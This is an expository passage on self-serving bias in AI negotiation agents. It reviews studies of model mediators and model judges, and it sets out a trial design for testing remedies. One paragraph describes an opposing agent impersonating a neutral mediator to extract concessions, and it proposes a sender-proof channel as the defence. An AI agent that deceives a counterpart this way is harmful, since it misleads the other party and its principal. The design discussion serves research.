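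### Model disputants with a model mediator

In AgentMediation, the simulation by Chen and colleagues, language models play every role. The disputants receive a summary of the case and state their claims. The mediator then proposes a solution, the disputants bargain for up to five rounds, and the mediator writes a final version. A mediation succeeds only if every disputant accepts the final version.

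With DeepSeek-V3 in all the roles and no instructions about how to behave, 82 percent of mediations succeeded. The success rate was 29 percent when one disputant was instructed to compete, meaning to put its own interests first, and 11 percent when all the disputants were. When all were instructed to collaborate, it was 99 percent.

Chen and colleagues then let the disputants reflect after each turn on the conversation and the other side's behaviour, and keep or change their strategy. In 100 cases, this raised the success rate of competitive disputants running GLM-4-Plus from 18 to 44 percent. With DeepSeek-V3, the rate barely changed, from 8 to 9 percent. The mediator had no new powers in either test. The GLM agents did better because they could abandon the instruction to compete, so the gain is evidence that changing disputants' instructions helps, not that neutral assessment does.

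A more relevant test is to leave out parts of the procedure. In 100 cases, DeepSeek-V3 agents with no assigned strategy succeeded 92 percent of the time with the full procedure and 84 percent without the mediator's first proposal, a difference that could be due to chance. Success fell to 61 percent without the closing stage, in which the mediator writes the final solution. Text written by a neutral party may therefore help agents finish a deal. But all the reported comparisons include a mediator, so they cannot show how many of these disputes the agents would have settled alone.

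The simulation also makes the mediator's job easier than it would be in the accident case. The mediator receives a list of facts taken from the record of how the real dispute was resolved, so it does not have to decide which witness to believe. But DeepSeek-V3 still cited only 30 percent of the legal provisions that experts had listed for the cases, or 36 percent when a search tool supplied ten provisions. Even a neutral mediator's estimate may be wrong if it overlooks most of the relevant law.

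Acceptance is a poor measure of a good deal here too. Disputants instructed to accommodate the other side accepted the solution in 97 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for disputants without instructions, but they were slightly less satisfied. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus now have successors.

### How easily advocates sway a model judge

An assessor who represents neither side can still favour the side that argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured this using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in each appeal had disagreed, so neither answer was plainly wrong. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups then decided the cases.

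Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored the arguments. But the strongest advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of its cases against the weakest, depending on the judge. In the earlier example of final-offer arbitration, the average award would be $35,000 if the merits were evenly balanced. If the plaintiff's agent had the same advantage as the strongest advocate had over the weakest, the average would rise to between $38,900 and $47,000.

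Some of this influence is legitimate, since a judge should respond to a better argument. Advocates given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments did slightly better than copies without one, which suggests that legal content mattered. But the judges consistently rated GPT-4o the weakest advocate, and neither of two law graduates who compared the same arguments did. The graduates also often disagreed with each other, choosing the same argument in only 100 of 180 pairs.

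Reversing the order of the two sides' arguments also changed the decision in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. For the models that changed least, much of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest rate, gave its usual answer only about 90 percent of the time even when it was given no arguments.

A model can be hard to persuade and still be a poor judge. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the hardest to sway, but it also changed its answer most often when the order changed, so it probably could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. Newer models have replaced the strongest ones in the study, so a developer would need to repeat the persuasion and order tests on the current model.

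### Keeping the assessor neutral

The assessor should see the evidence and both sides' arguments, but neither side's private instructions. Hearing from only one side can bias even an assessor who knows that the other side has a case. In an experiment that Korobkin describes, people who read only one party's arguments leaned towards that party, although they knew that the other had just as many. Models can be even easier to sway. After reading only an argument against their original decision, the model judges in Suttle and Lillis's study reversed it in 7 to 93 percent of trials.

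A mediator that looks for trades needs to know what each side wants, as the mediators in the jersey dispute did. A developer can divide the work between two instances. One estimates the award from the evidence alone, and the other receives that estimate and both sides' priorities. This keeps the estimate from shifting towards whatever the more stubborn side would accept.

The order of the two sides' material should vary between runs, as it should for a party's own role-free forecasts. If the estimate is $38,000 with the plaintiff's argument first and $28,000 with the defendant's first, the assessor can report the $33,000 average and the $10,000 spread. If an arbitrator picks a different winner when the order changes, the case should go to a person or to a larger panel of models.

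Objections to an assessment also need care. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning budgets, switched sides in 11 percent of trials when it read a case with an opposing argument, but in 55 percent when the same argument came as a reply to its own earlier decision. The GPT-5.1 judges became less likely to switch when the argument came as a reply. To keep whoever objects last from gaining an advantage, a fresh instance can assess the case with the objection and the other side's answer, without seeing the first estimate.

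The assessor's estimate may share the negotiators' errors if they all run on the same model. Using a model from another company may help, but it could have learned the same errors from similar training text. To check, a developer can collect cases whose awards are known but too recent or obscure for the models to have learned, ask each model to forecast the awards without giving it a role, and see whether their errors are correlated.

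The assessor's goal matters too. Korobkin argues that a mediator should press for settlement only if both parties would prefer it if they saw the facts, the legal risks and the costs accurately. He thinks many mediators push for settlement regardless. A model told to reach agreement might do the same, and agents that already concede too readily probably wouldn't resist.

### Information, trust and saving face

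Much of a neutral's value to people is that it lets them compromise without losing face. A lawyer who has promised a client victory can recommend a lower figure without seeming disloyal if a respected outsider proposed it. Either party can accept a neutral's proposal without appearing to give in to the other. A language-model agent has no pride to protect, so it may not get this benefit, but its principal may still need the neutral's report to justify the deal to a board or an insurer.

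The estimate can still be useful to an agent, but only if the agent has reason to believe it. An assessor's past errors are better evidence of its accuracy than its claim to be neutral. If the assessor's forecasts of real awards usually miss by $5,000 and the agent's own miss by $20,000, the agent should move most of the way towards the assessor's figure. Both principals could agree in advance how far their agents should move and have software adjust the agents' limits by that much, so that neither agent could dismiss the estimate because it was unwelcome.

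Reactive devaluation is harder to predict. An agent may have learned from human text to distrust an opponent's proposals and respect a mediator's. In that case, an opponent could win unwarranted concessions by passing off its own message as one from a neutral party. The platform hosting the talks should therefore deliver the estimate through a channel that neither negotiator can write to.

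## Testing a remedy on language-model agents

No trial of these remedies on pairs of language-model agents appears to have been published, so anyone who wants to rely on a remedy has to test it. The trial described here keeps the rules of the accident case but uses new disputes.

### Disputes that the models have not seen

A model's training data may include the accident case, the judge's award and the bias that the experiments found. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested how much such exposure matters by running famous psychology experiments on language models. One was the Asch conformity experiment, in which people say which line matches another in length after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B copied the wrong answer in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt named the experiment, in 39.2 percent when invented symbols replaced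 the lines, and never when the prompt presented the task as routine. Two Llama models almost never copied the wrong answer in any version.

The prompts should therefore not mention self-serving bias, except where the trial tests a warning about it. A researcher can also ask a fresh instance of the model which published study a case resembles, as *CogGym* (2026) did for 175 experiments on human cognition. This check is only a rough guide, because in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recognising a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to reproduce its results.

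Bose found that gpt-oss-120B ignored a misleading number when a question concerned real facts, but relied on it almost completely when the quantity was invented, perhaps because it had nothing else to go on. In an invented dispute, if the only sum in the file is the plaintiff's demand for $100,000, both agents' forecasts may move towards it. Each file should therefore include bills, repair estimates and awards in similar cases.

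Each dispute also needs a known settlement zone. Someone with legal training can read the file and set the award, which the agents do not see. The award and the fees then determine the zone. In a few extra disputes, the principals' limits should not overlap, so that no zone exists. These disputes test whether a remedy makes agents accept deals they should refuse.

The evidence has to be open to interpretation, or there will be no bias to reduce. The researcher can ask several instances of the model to predict the award in each case, without assigning them a role, and drop the cases on which they all agree.

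### The control, the remedies and the placebo

An arm is a group of pairs that receive the same treatment. This trial has seven:

- **Control.** The agents learn their roles, read the file, forecast the award and bargain.
- **Placebo.** The agents also write a neutral summary before the forecast.
- **Agreed procedure.** Before reading the file, the agents agree which kinds of evidence will set the figure.
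- **Late role.** The agents read the file and forecast the award before learning their roles.
- **Weaknesses.** Each agent lists the weaknesses of its own case before the forecast.
- **Warning.** The agents read a paragraph about self-serving bias.
- **Neutral estimate.** Both agents receive the same forecast from an instance with no role.

The placebo is there because an agent that lists weaknesses also goes back to the file and writes more before making its forecast. That alone might improve the forecast. The following placebo has 62 words, the same number as the prompt for listing weaknesses in the earlier section:

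> You represent the plaintiff. Summarise the main events in the file in three to five points, in the order they happened. For each point, give the page number and explain what happened, when, and who was there. Do not quote the file. Then estimate what a neutral judge would award, and give a range.

Other studies of language models have used similar controls. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing links that do not exist. The reminder strengthened internal features associated with analytical and causal reasoning, but a reminder of about the same length that mostly asked for a clear, properly formatted answer did not. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared a note that cited a mistaken source with a placebo, a plain statement of fact padded to the same length.

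Writing a neutral summary could slightly reduce the bias, since the advocate has to include facts that help the other side, and this is a reason to keep the control as well. Comparing this placebo with the control measures the effect of extra writing, and comparing the list of weaknesses with the placebo measures the effect of the list's content.

Other remedies need different comparisons. To test the neutral estimate, the researcher can compare it with a message of the same length from the same third party that contains no figure. The control is the right comparison for the late-role arm, because pairs in both do the same work in a different order.

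The analysis should allow for the possibility that a remedy does harm. In *CogBias* (2026), prompts meant to reduce bias raised accuracy by 5.9 percent on questions about social bias but lowered it by 4.4 percent on questions about errors of judgment. Effects also differ between models. *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026) had four models value the same necklace in photographs of a person dressed formally or for yard work. Claude Fable 5 valued it 3.32 times as highly when the person was dressed formally, and the ratio fell to 2.58 when the model was instructed to avoid the bias. The instruction had no reliable effect on GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 or Kimi K3, but there were ten or fewer usable answers per photograph, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

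### Running the negotiations

1. Give both agents the file and whatever their arm requires.
2. Have each agent forecast the award and give a range.
3. Copy each agent's session. Ask the copy what settlement would be fair, whatever the judge might award, and what is the worst settlement it would accept. Then close the copy.
4. Let the original agents talk and submit bids in a fixed format, while software checks whether the bids overlap.
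5. Record every bid, whether and when the pair settled, and what each principal has left after fees.

People who have written down what they consider a fair settlement may feel committed to it, and researchers cannot avoid this problem. With language-model agents, researchers can copy the session so that the agent that bargains is never asked what settlement would be fair.

Comparing an agent's private limit with its bids shows whether it is demanding more than it would accept. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had agents write a private note about acceptable terms before each message. When Claude 2 played against itself, both agents accepted the same terms in their notes in 61 percent of games, but they completed the agreement in only 26 percent. The models tested are now outdated, but newer agents could fail in the same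 way. Davidson and colleagues also found that GPT-4 agreed far more often when the prompt showed the round number, so the prompts in every arm should show it.

Scripted negotiators can test the software before any model bargains. If scripts that concede fail to settle, the fault is in the rules or the software. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, scripts that conceded more as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, and scripts that never conceded reached no agreements.

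Whichever agent moves first may have an advantage. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* reports that a buyer running Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 for a camera when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when the buyer made the first offer. To account for this, Davidson and colleagues had each model play both sides and both starting positions, then averaged the results. *PieArena* (2026) also had every pair of models play both role assignments and gave each model the first move in half of the games. Sealed bids remove the first offer, but one agent still speaks first, so the researcher should also balance the speaking order.

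### Measuring more than the deal rate

TERMS-Bench, the benchmark that separates talks with a possible deal from talks without one, shows that a settlement rate can leave out much about how well an agent negotiates. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to test 13 models, each of which bargained over a price in 1,800 simulated negotiations. The other side was a program that followed fixed rules and used a language model only to put its decisions into words. The researchers therefore knew the program's price limit, urgency and aggressiveness, and could calculate how well an ideal negotiator would have done.

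The researchers measured how much of the possible gain each agent won, overall and in completed deals, and how often it agreed when a deal was possible and when none was. They also measured how accurately it judged the other side and how often it broke the rules. Every model played the same negotiations, acting as buyer and seller equally often and moving first as often as second.

When a deal was possible, every model except GPT-4o-mini reached one in more than 93 percent of cases. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed most often, in 99.9 percent of cases, but won only 52 percent of the possible gain. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed almost as often and won 69 percent, so a trial measuring only settlement rates would have shown little difference between the two.

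Zhang and colleagues also gave agents the exact probabilities of the other side's limit, urgency and attitude, based on its behaviour so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1 percent of the distance to the ideal result. A better estimate may therefore do very little to change how an agent bargains.

Following the same approach, an experiment could add an arm in which both agents learn the true award. If a pair still fails to settle, their forecasts of the award cannot be the cause. The program in TERMS-Bench is less useful for testing fairness remedies directly, because it doesn't assess the evidence and so makes no fairness judgment to correct.

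### What the pattern of results means

| Expectation gap | Impasses | Likely explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Fewer | The remedy reduced the bias, and this helped pairs settle | Assign the size of the gap directly |
| Unchanged | Fewer | The agents are simply conceding more | Count the deals that an agent's own forecast says it should refuse |
| Smaller | Unchanged | The agents' instructions drive the refusals | Change the instruction to maximise, and look at the fairness judgments |
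| Unchanged | Unchanged | The remedy failed, or the trial was too small | Look at the margins of error |

The pattern in the first row is encouraging, but the remedy might reduce the gap and the impasses separately. In the 1997 experiment, listing weaknesses seemed both to shrink the disagreement and to make what remained matter less. A researcher can test whether the gap itself causes impasses by randomly giving some pairs of agents forecasts $5,000 apart and other pairs forecasts $25,000 apart, without the remedy. If it does, the pairs with the wider gap should reach more impasses. Researchers cannot assign beliefs to people this way, but an agent may also ignore a forecast it did not make.

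The gap may instead stay the same while more pairs settle. An agent that accepts a deal worse than the ruling it expects, after fees, has conceded without changing its forecast. Average payoffs may not reveal this, because equal concessions by both sides leave the average settlement unchanged. An agent may also settle because it has become less confident in the same forecast, which is why each agent in the trial gives a range.

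If the agents' forecasts converge but impasses continue, their fairness judgments help explain why. The list of weaknesses improved law students' forecasts without changing what they thought was fair, and agents might likewise refuse offers they still consider unfair. If the agents' fairness judgments have also converged, an instruction to hold out is the more likely cause. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 69.4 percent of 1,080 negotiations ended in agreement, and agreement was generally more common when agents had fairness-oriented goals than when both had aggressive ones.

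These patterns mean little if the control agents have no gap to begin with. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents claimed more credit for shared successes than blame for shared failures, but the difference was only 0.031, compared with 0.081 for people. This is another kind of self-serving judgment, but the result suggests that agents' forecasts might also differ less than people's. A small pilot would show whether they do.

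### Testing whether the bias depends on a motive

If something like a wish, rather than a coherence shift, causes the bias, the gap should grow with the stakes and disappear when the agent has no goal. The trial can test this by changing the agent's instructions but not the file.

The researcher can vary the stakes by saying that each $10,000 in the case is worth $1 to the principal in one version and $1,000 in another. The award and the fees must change by the same factor to keep the best choice the same. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varied the stakes of a prisoner's dilemma this way.

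An agent that responds to larger numbers may be responding to the numbers themselves rather than to the stakes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing only the units of the payoffs moved the rate of cooperation by up to 0.636, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that five models often moved in opposite directions. Yet in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o's choices hardly changed between $50 and $5,000 per point. A further version should therefore state the same stake in different units, such as 100,000 cents instead of $1,000. If the gap changes with the units, the agents are responding to the wording.

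The effect of fees needs a separate test. With an expectation gap of $22,000, fees of $2,000 a period leave no settlement zone even at the first bid, while fees of $10,000 leave a zone until the fourth bid. If agents are only maximizing money, they should settle more often with the higher fees, and their forecasts should stay the same. If the forecasts change with the fees, something other than the evidence is affecting them.

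To test role identity, one version of the prompt tells the agent to win for the plaintiff, another puts it on the plaintiff's side but asks only for an accurate forecast, and a third gives it no side. Researchers could also ask the agent to answer as a human lawyer would. A gap that appears only with this request would suggest that the model is imitating human advocates. *Artificial Effort* (2026) similarly crossed an offer of pay with a request to act like a human, and included a neutral prompt.

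### How many pairs the trial needs

Suppose that a share p₁ of pairs reach an impasse without the remedy and p₂ with it. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of this kind.

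| Impasses without the remedy | Impasses with the remedy | Pairs needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4% | about 22 |
| 35% | 10% | about 40 |
| 35% | 20% | about 135 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |

The top row uses the results of the 1997 experiment, so a trial of that size would detect only an unusually large effect. Even for an effect that large, the formula gives too small a sample, because it works poorly when one arm has almost no impasses. With 22 pairs per arm, an exact test would detect the fall in impasses about 70 percent of the time, so 30 pairs per arm would be safer.

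A fall from 35 to 20 percent would still be worth having, so 135 pairs per arm is a more sensible target. Testing five remedies at once also raises the chance of a false positive. The Holm correction, which evalci offers, tests the strongest of the five results at the 1 percent level instead of the 5 percent level. Planning for that level raises the target to about 200 pairs per arm, or 1,400 negotiations across the seven arms.

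If only 10 percent of control pairs in the pilot fail to settle, the trial needs far more pairs, and if almost none fail, it cannot show that a remedy prevents impasses. The researcher could make the disputes harder to settle by starting the talks with only one or two periods of fees left to avoid. Changes in the gap take fewer pairs to detect than changes in the impasse rate. If gaps have a standard deviation of $20,000, about 63 pairs per arm are enough to detect a $10,000 reduction.

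All these figures assume a different dispute for every pair in an arm. Running one dispute 135 times would mostly measure how agents behave in that dispute. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about groups of related test questions, which give misleadingly small margins of error if the analysis treats them as independent. The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey research, shows how much repetition costs:

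design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With 30 cases, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 300 negotiations are worth only about 55 independent ones. More runs would never bring the figure above 60, whereas 135 different cases run once each are worth 135. If repeats are unavoidable, the analysis should group them by case, and GYROval gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard method.

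Rewritten versions of a case are useful for checking whether a result depends on wording, but they should count as one case. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) created 40 such versions of each game, changing the story but not the payoffs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) grouped paraphrases of a question together in its analysis.

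It helps to use the same cases in every arm, as TERMS-Bench did with its models. The researcher can then compare the arms case by case, so differences in difficulty between cases affect the comparison less.

### Different models, one-sided remedies and new versions

Negotiating companies will often use different models, and testing a model against its own copy may not predict how it negotiates with another model. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents shared limited resources. When their interests conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8 percent of the best joint result, compared with 68.2 percent for two copies of GPT-5 Mini and 63.7 percent for two copies of Sonnet. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank when the agents' interests were more compatible. A trial with two models therefore needs four pairings, with each model as plaintiff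 against its own copy and against the other model.

A company also needs to know what happens if only its own agent receives the remedy. Cosentino and colleagues ran an experiment that informed neither side, either side alone, or both. When only one side was informed, that side tended to gain the least in return for its concessions. Repeating the experiment with a remedy in place of the information would show whether a plaintiff who uses the remedy alone gets a better result or only a quicker one. The main outcome should be the plaintiff's payoff after fees, including cases that did not settle.

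The results may not hold for the next version of the model. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 won 61 percent of the possible gain, up from 53 percent for GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 won 66 percent, down from 69 percent for Opus 4.6. All four models now have successors. Ríos and colleagues also concluded that better general reasoning does not necessarily make a model bargain rationally or without bias.

After a model update, a company should rerun the control and the placebo as well as the remedy it uses, since the new model may be less biased or concede more readily even without the remedy. It should record the exact model version and settings each time, and keep some of its test disputes unpublished so that later models can't learn them in training.
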